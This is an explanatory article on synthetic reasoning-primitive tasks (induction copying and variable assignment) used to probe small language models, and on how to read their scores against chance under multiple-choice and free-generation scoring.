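# Copying and variable assignment as tests of reasoning in small language models, and how to read their scores against chance

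## Small language models and the idea of a reasoning primitive

A reasoning primitive is a simple synthetic task meant to isolate one ability that larger reasoning problems need. *On the Inductive Bias of Stacking Towards Improving Reasoning* (Saunshi, Miryoosefi and colleagues at Google Research, 2024) presents two such tasks for small language models. In induction copying, the model sees a list of random words, then a repeated stretch of that list, and has to name the word that came next in the original list. In variable assignment, it sees statements such as a=3 and c=a and has to report the value of one variable, which is sometimes defined through others. Later studies have used both tasks to investigate whether a model's reasoning ability comes from its parameters, its layers or its training data. Many of the scores are close to chance, so they need careful interpretation.

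### How the models work

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Most of its training, the phase known as pretraining, is next-token prediction. The model is given a stretch of text and predicts what follows, and an optimiser then adjusts the model's numerical parameters, or weights, so that the token that really came next gets a slightly higher probability.

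Nearly all the models discussed here are Transformers. A Transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token position and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, in which a position collects information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. One trip through the stack is a forward pass, and network depth is the number of layers applied in that pass. Depth matters for any problem that takes several steps. A model can spread the steps over many forward passes by writing out its intermediate working, called a chain of thought. If it has to answer at once, it must do all the steps in one pass, so its depth limits how many it can do.

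Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gave the N tokens of some held-out text the probabilities p₁, …, p_N, then

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

Lower perplexity is better. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as an even choice among eight tokens. Papers often report the logarithm of perplexity instead and call it the loss.

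Researchers usually get a pretrained model to attempt a particular task in one of two ways. A few-shot prompt shows the model solved examples before the question (five in a five-shot prompt) and leaves its parameters unchanged. Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples of the task, which changes its parameters. In-context learning is the ability to use what is in the prompt without any change to the parameters. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* that a right answer does not by itself establish this ability, since the model may have drawn on the prompt, on associations stored in its parameters, or on both.

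"Small" here means roughly 360 million to 8 billion parameters. Definitions vary, and *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, sets the limit at about 20 billion. Researchers who study where abilities come from work at the lower end because they need to train many models from scratch, changing one thing at a time, and that quickly gets expensive. In Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained 64 models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters and put the cost of training one model of the largest size on a trillion tokens at roughly $100,000.

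### Why ordinary benchmarks are a poor guide at this size

The obvious way to test whether a model can reason is to give it problems that need reasoning, such as those in GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school mathematics problems. With eight solved examples in the prompt, the conventionally trained models of Saunshi and colleagues got 3.0% of GSM8K right at 2 billion parameters and 4.5% at 8 billion. Easier word problems help only a little. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 3.7% on them for a conventional model with 360 million parameters and about 14% for one with 1.7 billion.

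If two models both score 4% on a benchmark, those scores can't be used to rank them. Higher scores can also be noisy. Allen-Zhu (2025), in Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, found that changing the random starting point or the shuffle of the training data could move a benchmark score by 2 to 4 points for models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. Many published improvements at that scale are about 2 points. *Signal and Noise* (2025), which drew on 465 models and 30 benchmarks, reports that when scores are too close together or fluctuate too much, the ranking of small models poorly predicts the ranking of large ones.

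A low score partly reflects a model's training budget, so near-zero scores are not inevitable. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which documents the training of an open model, reports that the model's GSM8K score rose from 11.5% over the first five saved checkpoints to 59.1% over the last five, at about 4.2 trillion tokens. Most of the controlled experiments on reasoning primitives used smaller budgets of a few hundred billion tokens.

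The benchmarks also mix several abilities, which is a worse problem than the low scores. To solve a word problem, a model has to read the text, work out which operations to apply, and then do the arithmetic. Small models are very bad at arithmetic. When Saunshi and colleagues let an external calculator redo it, their conventional 2-billion-parameter model went from 15.4% to 27.1% on a group of word-problem sets. The effect is larger on their toy task, "pre-school math", which gives names to two small numbers and asks for a signed sum of them. A conventional model of about a billion parameters wrote the right expression 62% of the time but reached the right final answer 9.6% of the time, so it would have seemed unable to do the task if graded only on final answers.

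Memory is the other ingredient to separate out, and here the contrast between closed-book and open-book questions helps. A closed-book question comes alone, and the model must answer from whatever its parameters retained from training. An open-book question comes with a passage that contains the answer. The question-answering dataset TyDiQA exists in both forms, with the same questions, so that the passage makes the only difference. The 1-billion conventional model of Saunshi and colleagues scored 12.0 without the passage and 31.4 with it. Their 2-billion model, which has much the same design with twice as many layers, scored 12.8 and 42.5. On this dataset, then, the extra layers did a great deal for using a text and almost nothing for remembering one. (On TriviaQA, another closed-book set, the larger model did gain more than five points, so one should not lean too hard on the 12.8.)

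Open-book questions are still a rough test of reasoning. The model may already know the answer, and much of the work is reading comprehension. Saunshi and colleagues reasonably assume that these questions need "some reasoning abilities".

A model can also score well on standard benchmarks and still often fail a simple two-step task. Allen-Zhu gave pretrained models three birth years, such as "Ann was born in 1987", followed by three statements such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", and had them complete a sentence about Bob's year of birth without writing out any steps. Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time. His 8-billion-parameter Transformers, which scored above 60% on the broad multiple-choice exam MMLU, got about 50% when the prompt held nothing else, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when he added 500 tokens of unrelated text. No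 other model did reliably better than guessing. The task has the same structure as variable assignment, but in English, since the model must follow one link from Bob to Ann and then find Ann's birth year.

### Where the primitives came from

Saunshi and colleagues set out to make pretraining more efficient, not to design a reasoning test. Their method, MIDAS, starts with a shallow network and deepens it in stages. To compare it fairly with conventional training, they stored about 500 billion tokens of training data in advance and fed every model the same tokens in the same order. At 2 billion parameters, the two methods ended with almost identical losses on held-out text (1.926 for the conventional model and 1.929 for MIDAS) and similar closed-book scores. But on math word problems, with the calculator, the conventional model averaged 27% and the MIDAS model 38%.

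Better benchmark scores are usually expected to come from better text prediction, but the two models predicted text equally well. They were also trained on the same data, so the data could not explain the gap. The authors concluded that the training method itself has an inductive bias, meaning a tendency to settle on one kind of solution among the many that predict text equally well. To check that the gap was not just an accident of the final checkpoint, they also plotted benchmark accuracy against loss throughout training. The two models followed much the same line on closed-book questions, but their lines diverged on open-book questions and word problems.

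Word problems and reading comprehension mix so many things that it was still unclear *what* the MIDAS models were doing better. To find out, the authors made up three tasks, the reasoning primitives: induction copying, variable assignment and the pre-school math already mentioned. The words in the copying task can be strings of random letters and the variables have arbitrary values, so a model can't rely on memorised facts about the world. The tasks contain little language to understand, and copying and variable assignment need no arithmetic. In those two, a model only has to find something in the prompt and, in the harder versions of variable assignment, use it to find something else. The authors conjecture that the primitives measure basic capabilities for reasoning from a context, but building the tasks does not test that conjecture.

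The term "reasoning primitive" is older than these tasks. In *LIME*, Wu, Rabe and colleagues (2021) took three "reasoning primitives" from the logician Charles Peirce: deduction, induction and abduction. They turned each into a symbol puzzle and used the puzzles to prepare a network for mathematical proofs. In the deduction task, the network is given a rule such as A\*A+B=C and the substitutions A→a, B→b and C→d+e, and must produce a\*a+b=d+e. In the other two tasks, it must produce the rule or the substitutions instead. A year later, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) used similar puzzles as tests in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), a large benchmarking project from Stanford. HELM's primitives include pattern matching (spotting which rule applies), variable substitution (applying it), rule induction, nested brackets and short stories in which the model must keep track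 of who is where. The stated purpose was much the same as in 2024, to separate reasoning from language and knowledge as far as possible.

The shared vocabulary is misleading, though. In HELM's variable substitution, the model must rewrite a string, whereas in variable assignment it must return a value that the prompt already contains. The "induction" in induction copying refers to the induction head, an attention mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it, and not to Peirce's inference from cases to a general rule. Use of the label "reasoning primitive" also varies. *Reasoning Primitives in Hybrid and Non-Hybrid LLMs* (2026) applies it to recall and to state tracking, which involves carrying variable values through a chain of updates.

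Allen-Zhu makes a strong case for testing one skill at a time with synthetic tasks, for the reasons given above, but his first rule is that the tasks must not be shallow, and he gives copying as an example of a shallow task. Small networks with few layers can learn it easily, so it does not show what a deeper architecture is good for. His own tasks include following a chain of up to 16 links. His objection is strongest when researchers train a network on the task itself. The Google group mostly tested models pretrained on ordinary text, so their results show whether a model picked up the skill without being taught it, which a given small model may fail to do even if copying is easy to learn.

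### Models that separate depth, size and data

It is hard to find out where an ability comes from by comparing ordinary models. A larger model typically has more parameters, more layers and more training text, and any of these could be the reason it does better. Researchers now routinely use two unusual kinds of model to avoid this problem.

A depth-grown model begins pretraining with few layers and gains more in stages by duplicating layers in the middle. MIDAS divides the network into blocks of, for example, four layers. At each stage, it copies the middle block and inserts the copy right after the original. Training then continues, so the weights of the two blocks can diverge. A 24-layer model built this way starts with 4 layers and grows to 8, 12, 16, 20 and then 24.

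LIDAS, which Kapl and colleagues introduced in 2025, differs from MIDAS only in which layers it copies. It copies the layers at the middle of the whole stack, regardless of block boundaries. In a network with layers 1 to 8, MIDAS repeats layers 1 to 4, which gives 1234 1234 5678, while LIDAS repeats layers 3 to 6, which gives 123456 3456 78. When the number of blocks is odd, the two methods copy the same layers.

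A looped model applies the same block of layers several times in each forward pass. A block of four layers that runs six times has a network depth of 24 but only four layers' worth of parameters. The repeated layers always stay identical, unlike the copies in a grown model, which become independent once training resumes. Some versions keep separate layers at the bottom and top and loop only the middle. One design in *From Growing to Looping* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2026) has four separate layers, then a four-layer block that runs four times, then four more separate layers, which makes 12 distinct layers and a network depth of 24.

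Looping lets an experimenter change network depth and parameter count independently. Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, compared each looped model with two ordinary ones. A four-layer block run six times, for example, has as many parameters as an ordinary four-layer model and the same depth as an ordinary 24-layer model, but only a sixth of that model's layer parameters. If a task needs depth, the looped model should beat the four-layer model, and if the task also needs parameters, it should lose to the 24-layer model. All three models train on the same text, so differences in data can't explain either result.

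Comparing a grown model with a conventional one controls for more variables. A finished MIDAS or LIDAS model has the same shape, parameter count and depth as a conventional model, and in these experiments it was trained on the same text. It also takes less compute to train, because the early stages run a shallower network. If it scores higher on a reasoning primitive, parameter count, depth and training data cannot explain the difference, which leaves how training came to use the layers.

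## How the copying and variable-assignment tasks are built

Both tasks come from short programs that generate random examples. The details of these programs determine what a model has to do to answer correctly and which shortcuts it can take.

### Induction copying

In 2024, Saunshi and colleagues built each copying problem in four steps:

1. Draw ten three-letter words.
2. Pick a contiguous stretch of five of them at random.
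3. Write out the ten words, followed by the stretch.
4. Leave a blank for the word that came after the stretch in the original list.

Here is a problem with new words in their format:

```
Fill in blank:
vko tep zuj hsa lqi wob fyn rcd mux gea zuj hsa lqi wob fyn ___. ->
```

The stretch runs from the third word to the seventh, so the answer is the eighth word, rcd. A stretch can't include the tenth word, because nothing comes after it, so it starts at one of the first five positions. The answer is therefore always one of the last five words in the list. It is six to ten words before the blank, so a model can't solve the task by copying from a fixed distance.

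If the ten words are all different, a model needs only the last word of the stretch, fyn. It can find the earlier fyn and read off the word after it, and the other four words just confirm the place. Repeats are rare when the letters are random, because there are 17,576 possible three-letter strings. Only about one list in 400 would contain a repeat by accident.

The blank and the arrow make the task a little harder than the simplified example in the main text of the 2024 paper. That example stops right after the last word of the stretch, so the model would only have to continue the text. In the real prompt, the model has to answer after an arrow. A five-shot prompt contains five earlier arrows, each followed by the answer to a different problem, and a plain induction head working from the final arrow would return one of those answers. The model has to go back past the blank to fyn and start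 from there, in a prompt that already holds 95 list words and answers.

The second version of the task uses ordinary words:

```
Fill in blank:
jug hen map oak rib toe fox cup bed ice map oak rib toe fox ___. ->
```

The answer is cup. It is hard to predict whether real words or random letters should be easier. A model's vocabulary probably has a single token for cup, but the model may have to assemble rcd from pieces. But familiar words also carry associations, and a model trained on a lot of stories may tend to follow fox with hen. Results differ between studies. Both models that Saunshi and colleagues tested did better with random letters (24.3% against 17.8% for the MIDAS model), while all five 1.7-billion-parameter models that Kapl and colleagues tested in 2025 did better with real words.

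### Variable assignment

The printed prompts for variable assignment all follow one pattern:

1. Choose five letters as variables and give each a different number.
2. For chain depth 1, take five new letters and set each equal to one of the first five variables, using every one of those once.
3. For chain depth 2, take another five letters and link them in the same way to the variables from step 2.
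4. Ask for the value of one variable from the last group.

Each of the eleven problems that Saunshi and colleagues print uses five different numbers between 0 and 24. Independent draws from that range would often produce a repeat, so the generator apparently excludes repeats.

The block below works for all three chain depths. It has several statements on each row to save space, but in the real prompts each statement is on its own line.

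```
r=17   b=4    k=21   m=9    t=12
g=t    p=k    d=r    x=m    f=b
s=x    n=f    h=p    q=g    w=d
```

| Chain depth | Rows in the prompt | Queried variable | Lookups | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | first | k | k=21 | 21 |
| 1 | first two | p | p=k, then k=21 | 21 |
| 2 | all three | h | h=p, then p=k, then k=21 | 21 |

The number of lookups is always one more than the chain depth. The block contains five chains, each ending in its own number, and the query concerns only one of them. A model that follows the first link correctly but makes a mistake later can still answer with a number from the block, but most of those numbers are wrong.

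Raising the chain depth also lengthens the prompt, from 5 statements to 10 and then 15. A drop in accuracy from chain depth 0 to chain depth 1 could therefore come from the extra lookup or from the additional statements. Asking for k in the full 15-statement block would separate the two effects, since that question needs only one lookup. In the printed prompts, however, the queried variable always belongs to the last group.

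No variable changes its value within a problem, which makes the task simpler than state tracking. The few-shot format brings back some of the difficulty. A five-shot prompt at chain depth 0 contains six problems with five variables each, or 30 variables for 26 letters. Some letters must therefore appear with different values in different problems, and the model has to use the value from the current problem. At chain depth 2, the six problems contain 90 variables.

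### The three templates

The same assignments can go into any of three templates. For a query about k at chain depth 0, the templates change only the text around the lines r=17, b=4, k=21, m=9 and t=12.

| Template | Before the assignments | After the assignments |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | "Fill in blank:" | "k=\_\_\_. ->" |
| Math | "The following is a set of simple mathematical equations." | "What is the numerical value of k?" and the label "Answer:" |
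| Code | "The following is a very short Python program.", an instruction to use it to work out the queried variable, and the label "Program:" | The label "Question:", then "What is the value of k?" and the label "Answer:" |

The math and code templates explain in English what the lines are and what the model should do with them, while the basic template leaves the model to infer this from the solved examples. The program in the code template would run, since every variable has a value before another one refers to it. The three templates pose the same logical problem, but small models' scores differ greatly between them.

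### Pre-school math

The third primitive, pre-school math, adds a calculation. The prompt assigns one-digit numbers to two variables and defines a third in terms of them, for example p=3, c=9 and w=-p+c. When asked for w, the model should write "-3+9=6", which requires looking up both values, substituting them into the expression and calculating the result. Because the model writes the expression before the result, it doesn't have to do all of this in a single forward pass.

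Saunshi and colleagues score the answers in two ways. Without a calculator, the final number has to be right. With a "calculator", they check only the expression, so "-3+9=5" would count as correct. No calculator runs here, unlike on the word problems, where a program redid the model's arithmetic. The two methods rank the models differently. The MIDAS model scores higher than the conventional model on expressions (69.5% versus 62%) but lower on final answers (7.8% versus 9.6%).

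Arithmetic errors explain most of the losses. In a separate test of bare sums such as +1+9, the MIDAS model got 9.7% right and the conventional model 10.3%. If choosing the expression and doing the sum were independent, the MIDAS model would get about 6.7% of final answers right and the conventional model about 6.4%, not far below their actual scores. The paper treats arithmetic as memorization in models this small and uses the calculator version in its main comparison.

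Scored this way, pre-school math is a rewriting task, in which the model has to turn -p+c into -3+9. It is therefore more similar to HELM's variable substitution than variable assignment is. None of the later papers compared below includes pre-school math among its reasoning primitives.

### What the design rules out

Random words and arbitrary values help prevent a model from answering with memorised phrases or facts. Random letters do this slightly better than real words, which the model has seen before, though not in the same sequence. In variable assignment, a model may have learned programmers' habits, such as starting a counter with i=0, but these will usually lead it to the wrong answer when the values are drawn at random.

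Variable assignment uses small numbers, so its answers are only one or two digits long. Pre-school math also uses small numbers, but its sums were still too hard for these models.

In their 2025 paper on looped models, Saunshi and colleagues go further. They argue that the tasks are synthetic and unrelated to the pretraining data, so solving them requires reasoning from context rather than memorisation. Memorised facts won't supply the answers, but it is too strong to say that the tasks are unrelated to the pretraining data. In the 2024 models, 17% of that data came from GitHub, a site that hosts program code, so the models had seen a great many lines of the form x=y. They may well have learned from such lines what an assignment is and how to look one up. A model trained on less code might fail for lack of practice with the notation.

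### Why the authors connect the tasks to reading and mathematics

Saunshi and colleagues took the idea for the copying task from research on induction heads, which other researchers had proposed as the basic mechanism behind in-context learning. If that proposal is right, a model that copies poorly should also be poor at using the rest of its prompt. Kapl and colleagues (2026) describe the task more modestly, as a test of whether a model can follow the structure of a sequence without help from meaning.

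Variable assignment is meant to test whether a model can attach a value to a name, and do so repeatedly. The authors conjecture that this is a core function in reasoning from a context, "particularly in math". They don't explain the connection, but a word problem can contain links like the one from Bob to Ann in Allen-Zhu's birth-year task, which has chain depth 1. Pre-school math is even closer to a word problem, because the model has to handle two values at once and combine them.

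All three tasks, though, leave out most of what makes a word problem hard. Ordinary prose links quantities through pronouns and paraphrases, and the reader has to decide which quantities are relevant. A failure at chain depth 0 is therefore more informative than a success, since a model that can't find k=21 in five lines is unlikely to keep track of the quantities in a story.

### Differences between the published versions

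Later papers report an average for "reasoning primitives", but they don't all average the same tasks.

| Version | Copying | Templates | Chain depths in the few-shot results | Pre-school math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saunshi and colleagues, 2024 | random letters and real words | basic, math, code | 0, 1 and 2, listed separately | yes |
| Saunshi and colleagues, 2025 | none | math, code | 0 and 1 | no |
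| Kapl and colleagues, 2025 | random letters and real words | basic, math, code | almost certainly 0 | no |
| Kapl and colleagues, 2026 | random letters and real words | basic, math, code | almost certainly 0 | no |

The 2025 average for looped models combines four scores, two at chain depth 0 and two at chain depth 1. Guessing scores 20% on these tasks, so a model that solved every problem at chain depth 0 and guessed at chain depth 1 would average 60%. The model that ran a four-layer block six times came close to this pattern, with an average of 56.9%. It scored 87.9% and 90.0% at chain depth 0 but only 24.8% on both templates at chain depth 1. Its average therefore reflects near-mastery of single lookups and very little beyond that, rather than middling performance on everything.

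In their 2025 paper, Kapl and colleagues average five scores, two for copying and one for each variable-assignment template. They don't state a chain depth, but their only printed example of variable assignment has chain depth 0, and their scores also suggest that depth. Their conventional 1.7-billion-parameter model got 64.2% on the code template, whereas no model in the two papers from Google scored above 31.4% at chain depth 1 with a five-shot prompt. In their follow-up paper, Kapl and colleagues use chain depths 1 and 2 for fine-tuning and note that most models stay near chance at those depths without fine-tuning. *UpLoop* (2026), which presents a more efficient way to train looped models, also reports variable-assignment scores by template without stating a chain depth. Its best scores, 91.1% for math and 91.2% for code, again suggest chain depth 0.

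The number of problems per task also has to be partly inferred. Saunshi and colleagues give a figure, 1,000, only for the test of their fine-tuned models. The 2025 results of Kapl and colleagues are consistent with that number. They report scores to two decimal places, but all 55 scores on the primitives are whole tenths of a percentage point, such as 13.30. With 1,000 problems, each problem is worth a tenth of a point. The 2026 averages are all multiples of 0.02, as expected when averaging five tasks of that size.

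The 2024 paper prints a sample prompt for every variant and expresses the hope that others will use its dataset. Kapl and colleagues instead wrote their own version from the published descriptions, which suggests that they had no ready-made files. They built it as a multiple-choice test in the language model evaluation harness, an open-source program for running benchmarks. The descriptions leave some decisions to whoever rebuilds the tasks, such as which real words to use and whether a word may occur twice in a list. The new version also makes small changes. The copying prompt begins "Fill in the blank:" instead of "Fill in blank:", and the list and stretch lengths of ten and five appear only as examples.

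The models' training differs far more than the wording. The conventional 1-billion-parameter models in the two Google papers have the same width and the same number of layers and attention heads. At chain depth 0, the 2024 model scored 49.7% on the code template and 50.1% on the math template, while Saunshi and colleagues report 71.1% and 72.5% for the 2025 model. The older model was trained on about twice as many tokens, but its training mixed next-token prediction with filling in gaps, and its text came from a different collection. The gap of more than 20 points is as large as many of the effects that these papers attribute to growing or looping, so comparing scores within a paper is safer than comparing them between papers.

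## What a guesser scores under each answer format

The score from guessing on these tasks depends on how the evaluation turns a model's probabilities into an answer. In multiple-choice scoring, the evaluator lists candidate answers and uses the model's probabilities to select one. In free generation, the model writes an answer and a program checks it. A weak model can score very differently under the two methods.

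### Multiple-choice scoring

A language model can take a multiple-choice test without seeing a list of options. The evaluation program attaches each candidate to the end of the prompt in turn and looks up the probability that the model gave to each of the candidate's tokens. If x is the prompt and the candidate c consists of the tokens c₁, …, c_m, its score is

$$S(c) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \ln P(c_i \mid x, c_1, \dots, c_{i-1})$$

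The candidate with the highest probability counts as the model's answer. For example, in the problem r=17, b=4, k=21, m=9, t=12, the correct answer to a question about k is 21. If the model gives 21 a probability of 11% and each of the other four numbers less than that, its answer counts as correct, even if it gives a line break 40%.

Every extra token lowers S(c) because it multiplies the candidate's probability by a number below one. Many evaluators therefore divide S(c) by the number of tokens, which is called length normalisation. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a study of what probes inside language models detect, uses this method, scoring each candidate by the average log probability of its tokens.

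This choice can matter even for answers of one or two digits. Suppose the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits numbers into single digits. Then the probability of 17 is the probability of 1 times the probability of 7 after 1, so it can't be higher than the probability of 1. If both numbers are candidates, 17 can never get the higher unnormalised score, however well the model tracks variables. One of the problems Saunshi and colleagues print has this combination (q=12, k=17, l=1, y=3, a=6, with a question about k). If the five numbers are drawn at random from 0 to 24, the right answer has two digits in 15 cases out of 25, and in one sixth of those cases its first digit is among the other four candidates. A perfect model would then fail 10% of the problems.

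Normalising removes this problem. If the model gives 1 a probability of 0.5 and then 7 a probability of 0.9, the average log probability is −0.40 for 17 and −0.69 for 1, so 17 scores higher. A tokenizer that keeps numbers whole or an end marker after each candidate would also solve it. The problem probably didn't affect the 2024 scores, since the MIDAS model reached 92.8% on the math template at chain depth 0.

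However, normalising introduces its own bias. Once a model has produced the first piece of a random word such as rcd, the remaining pieces are easy to predict, so averaging favours words that the tokenizer splits into several pieces.

### Free generation

In free generation, the model usually adds its most probable next token to the text and repeats, which is called greedy decoding. It can write a letter, an explanation or a number from an earlier example, all of which score zero. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026), which compares prompts for a model tuned for longevity research, therefore assigns no chance level to questions with free-form numeric answers.

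We can still calculate how often a particular guessing strategy would succeed. In copying, writing three random letters would be right once in 17,576 attempts on average, and picking a random word from the 95 in a five-shot prompt would be right about 1% of the time. In variable assignment, guessing a random number from 0 to 24 would be right 4% of the time. A five-shot prompt at chain depth 0 contains 35 numbers, counting the answers to the examples. Picking one of these at random would be right about 6% of the time, which is more than 1 in 35 because some of the earlier numbers match the answer by coincidence.

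A model that scores 20% by free generation has therefore learned to answer with a number and to take that number from the current problem. Under multiple-choice scoring it needs neither skill, because the options are already numbers from the problem.

### Where the 10% and 20% come from

The published chance levels assume that the guesser picks uniformly from the possible answers in the current problem, only one of which is right. Chance is therefore 1/10 for copying, which has ten list words, and 1/5 for variable assignment, which has five numbers. Chain depth doesn't change the chance level for variable assignment, because longer chains add letters to the prompt but no numbers.

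Uniform guessing earns 1/k with k candidates even if some answers are correct more often than others. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, give the short proof. If answer j is correct with probability q_j, the guesser's accuracy is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} q_j \cdot \frac{1}{k} = \frac{1}{k}$$

since the q_j add up to 1. A guesser that always gives the same answer is a different matter. On one task in *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts*, repeating a single label was right 82.3% of the time. That trick fails on the reasoning primitives, because every problem has new words or numbers.

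When tasks have different numbers of candidate answers, the chance level for their average score is the average of 1/k, where k is the number of candidates in each task. Two copying tasks at 10% and three variable-assignment tasks at 20% give (10 + 10 + 20 + 20 + 20)/5 = 16%. The shallowest conventional model that Kapl and colleagues built on the 1.7-billion-parameter design in 2026 had four layers and averaged 16.58%, about what guessing would score.

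For more complicated scoring rules, it can be easier to run a guesser than to derive its score. Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report what an agent that responds at random would get at each scoring level of *CogArena*, a benchmark that puts AI agents through psychology experiments in a web browser.

The five solved examples don't change any of these chance levels. A uniform guesser gets 20% on variable assignment however many examples the prompt contains, because the list of candidates stays the same. But the examples show the model that the answer is a bare number after an arrow, which helps most in free generation. They can also bias the model, for instance towards an answer that has just appeared in an example.

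### Which format the published scores used

It isn't clear which answer format produced the 2024 scores. Saunshi and colleagues list 10% and 20% under "random guessing" but never describe a set of answer options. Their printed prompts contain no options, but they could still have scored the model on a fixed set, since likelihood scoring doesn't need the options in the prompt. They give no guessing level for pre-school math, but at least that task must have involved generation, because they graded the expression that the model wrote.

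At chain depth 2, the two models scored between 17.7% and 20.4% on the three templates. These scores fit both answer formats. A model that can't do the task would get similar scores under multiple choice, or under free generation if five examples had taught it to answer with one of the five numbers in the problem.

Kapl and colleagues describe the answer format in two conflicting ways in their 2025 paper. In the appendix with the detailed results, they say that the primitives use a multiple-choice format with five examples, and they derive the 10% and 20% chance scores from that. In the evaluation appendix, which covers tests that skip or swap layers, they say they "decode with greedy top-1", name the reasoning primitives among the benchmarks, and add that this matches the protocol for the unmodified model. Both descriptions can't be literally true of the same scores. Perhaps the second was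 meant mainly for the word problems, which do need generation. The 2026 paper by Kapl and colleagues describes all evaluations of the primitives as multiple choice.

Neither group seems to have released code that would settle the question. The chance levels of 10% and 20% are well supported for the main results of Kapl and colleagues. They apply to the 2024 scores only if the models' answers came from the ten words or five numbers in the current problem, either because the test restricted answers to those options or because the models tended to produce them anyway.

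### Informed guesses in copying

A guesser can do better than uniform guessing if it has a reason to rule some candidates out. If it narrows the list to m candidates and picks one of them at random, its expected accuracy is

$$\frac{P(\text{the right answer is among the } m)}{m}$$

The papers give no informed-guess levels for the primitives. The levels below are new calculations based on how the problems are built and on the assumption that the repeated stretch is equally likely to start at any of its five possible positions.

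The answer is always one of the last five words in the list. It is also never one of the five repeated words, because it comes right after them. Either fact alone is enough to double the chance level.

| Guessing rule for copying | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|
| Any of the ten list words | 10% |
| One of the five repeated words | 0% |
| One of the five words that are not repeated | 20% |
| One of the last five words in the list | 20% |
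| Always the tenth word | 20% |
| One of the last five words, leaving out repeated ones | 45.7% |

The last row combines the two facts. If the stretch starts at the first word, it covers none of the last five words, and five candidates remain. If it starts at the second word, it covers one of them and four remain, and so on down to a single candidate when the stretch starts at the fifth word. The expected accuracy is

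$$\frac{1}{5}\left(\frac{1}{5}+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{3}+\frac{1}{2}+1\right) \approx 45.7\%$$

A model would have to keep track of positions in the list to use that rule, so 45.7% is not a realistic baseline for a small language model. Avoiding repeated words, which scores 20%, is a more serious rival explanation, because language models are known to do something similar. *Position* (2025), a critique of reasoning tests for models that have had only pretraining, describes a circuit that completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a bottle to". The circuit finds the names in the text, suppresses the one that occurs twice and outputs the other. *Position* argues that mechanisms like this, which serve only to continue text plausibly, can produce answers that look like logical reasoning. In a copying problem, the same mechanism would leave the five words that occur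 once, and picking one of them at random scores 20% without any copying.

This means fewer of the published scores look like evidence of copying. The 2025 results of Kapl and colleagues include 22 copying scores, two for each of eleven models. All 22 are above 10%, but only 8 are above 20%, and just one of those 8 comes from a model with 360 million parameters. In the 2024 results, the MIDAS model scored 17.8% on real words, well above the conventional model's 10.3% but below what a guesser would score by avoiding repeats.

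A model that scores between 10% and 20% may still be able to copy. It might copy correctly on 5% of the problems and guess uniformly on the rest, which gives 14.5%. But it would get the same score if it only avoided repeated words on 45% of the problems and guessed uniformly on the rest. The wrong answers could help distinguish the two, because a model that avoids repeats would choose a repeated word less often than a uniform guesser, which would do so in five out of nine errors on average.

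### Habits in variable assignment

Informed guessing helps less on variable assignment. If the queried variable is equally likely to be any of the five, a guesser that always picks the last number in the prompt is right 20% of the time, and so is one that always picks the first or the largest. Arbitrarily ruling out candidates doesn't help either. A guesser that drops two of the five numbers keeps the right one with probability 3/5 and then picks it with probability 1/3, so it is also right 20% of the time.

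The printed problems show no pattern that a guesser could exploit. In the five different problems at chain depth 0, the queried variable is the first one twice, the second once and the fourth twice. The last variable is never queried, but five random queries would miss it about a third of the time.

At greater chain depths, a model can follow some of the links and still score no better than chance. Given h=p, p=k and k=21, a model might follow h to p but get no further. All five numbers are still possible at that point, so it scores 20%, the same as a guesser. A score at chance on chain depth 2 therefore doesn't show that the model failed at the first link.

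Two other habits produce different scores under the two formats:

| Habit | Free generation | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| At chain depth 1 or 2, write whatever stands to the right of the queried variable | 0% (the answer is a letter) | 20%, if the model then guesses among the numbers |
| Give the value that the same letter had in an earlier example | 4% | 20%, if the model guesses whenever that value isn't a candidate |

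The figures for the second habit assume that the numbers in different problems are independent. The old value then equals the right answer in 1 case out of 25, or 4%, and is among the five candidates in 5 cases out of 25. In the other 20 cases, the model has to choose another number, and guessing among the five candidates adds 0.8 × 20% = 16%. The total is 20%, the same as random guessing, so the multiple-choice score doesn't reveal the habit, while free generation would.

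### Scores below chance

A model that guesses should score near chance. A model that scores well below chance over many problems must be using information about the problems, but in the wrong way. For example, a model that always picked a repeated word in the copying task would score 0%, which a guesser would almost never do over 1,000 problems.

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, found small models scoring below chance during pretraining. They used sentences like the one about John, Mary and the store, and compared the scores a model gave the two names. Guessing would be right half the time. They followed models from the Pythia family, whose developers released 154 checkpoints per model. The 160-million-parameter model began near 50%, fell to 31.7% after 2,000 training steps, and later rose almost to 100%. Its general ability to predict text improved throughout,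 with the loss falling from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000. The dip also appeared in all nine further runs that varied the random seed, the order of the data or the starting weights, with an average low point of 27.7%.

At the low point, the model preferred the name that occurred twice. Reversing its answers would have made them right 68.3% of the time, so it clearly distinguished the two names. To find the cause, Dahiya and Blondin selected 21 of the model's 144 attention heads (the separate units that make up its attention layers) on one set of prompts and tested them on another. Replacing each selected head's output with its average over prompts without a repeated name moved the model's preference towards the correct name. When they changed the name that these heads read at its first mention, the heads' contribution shifted to the new name, which is good evidence that the heads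 were copying the name they read.

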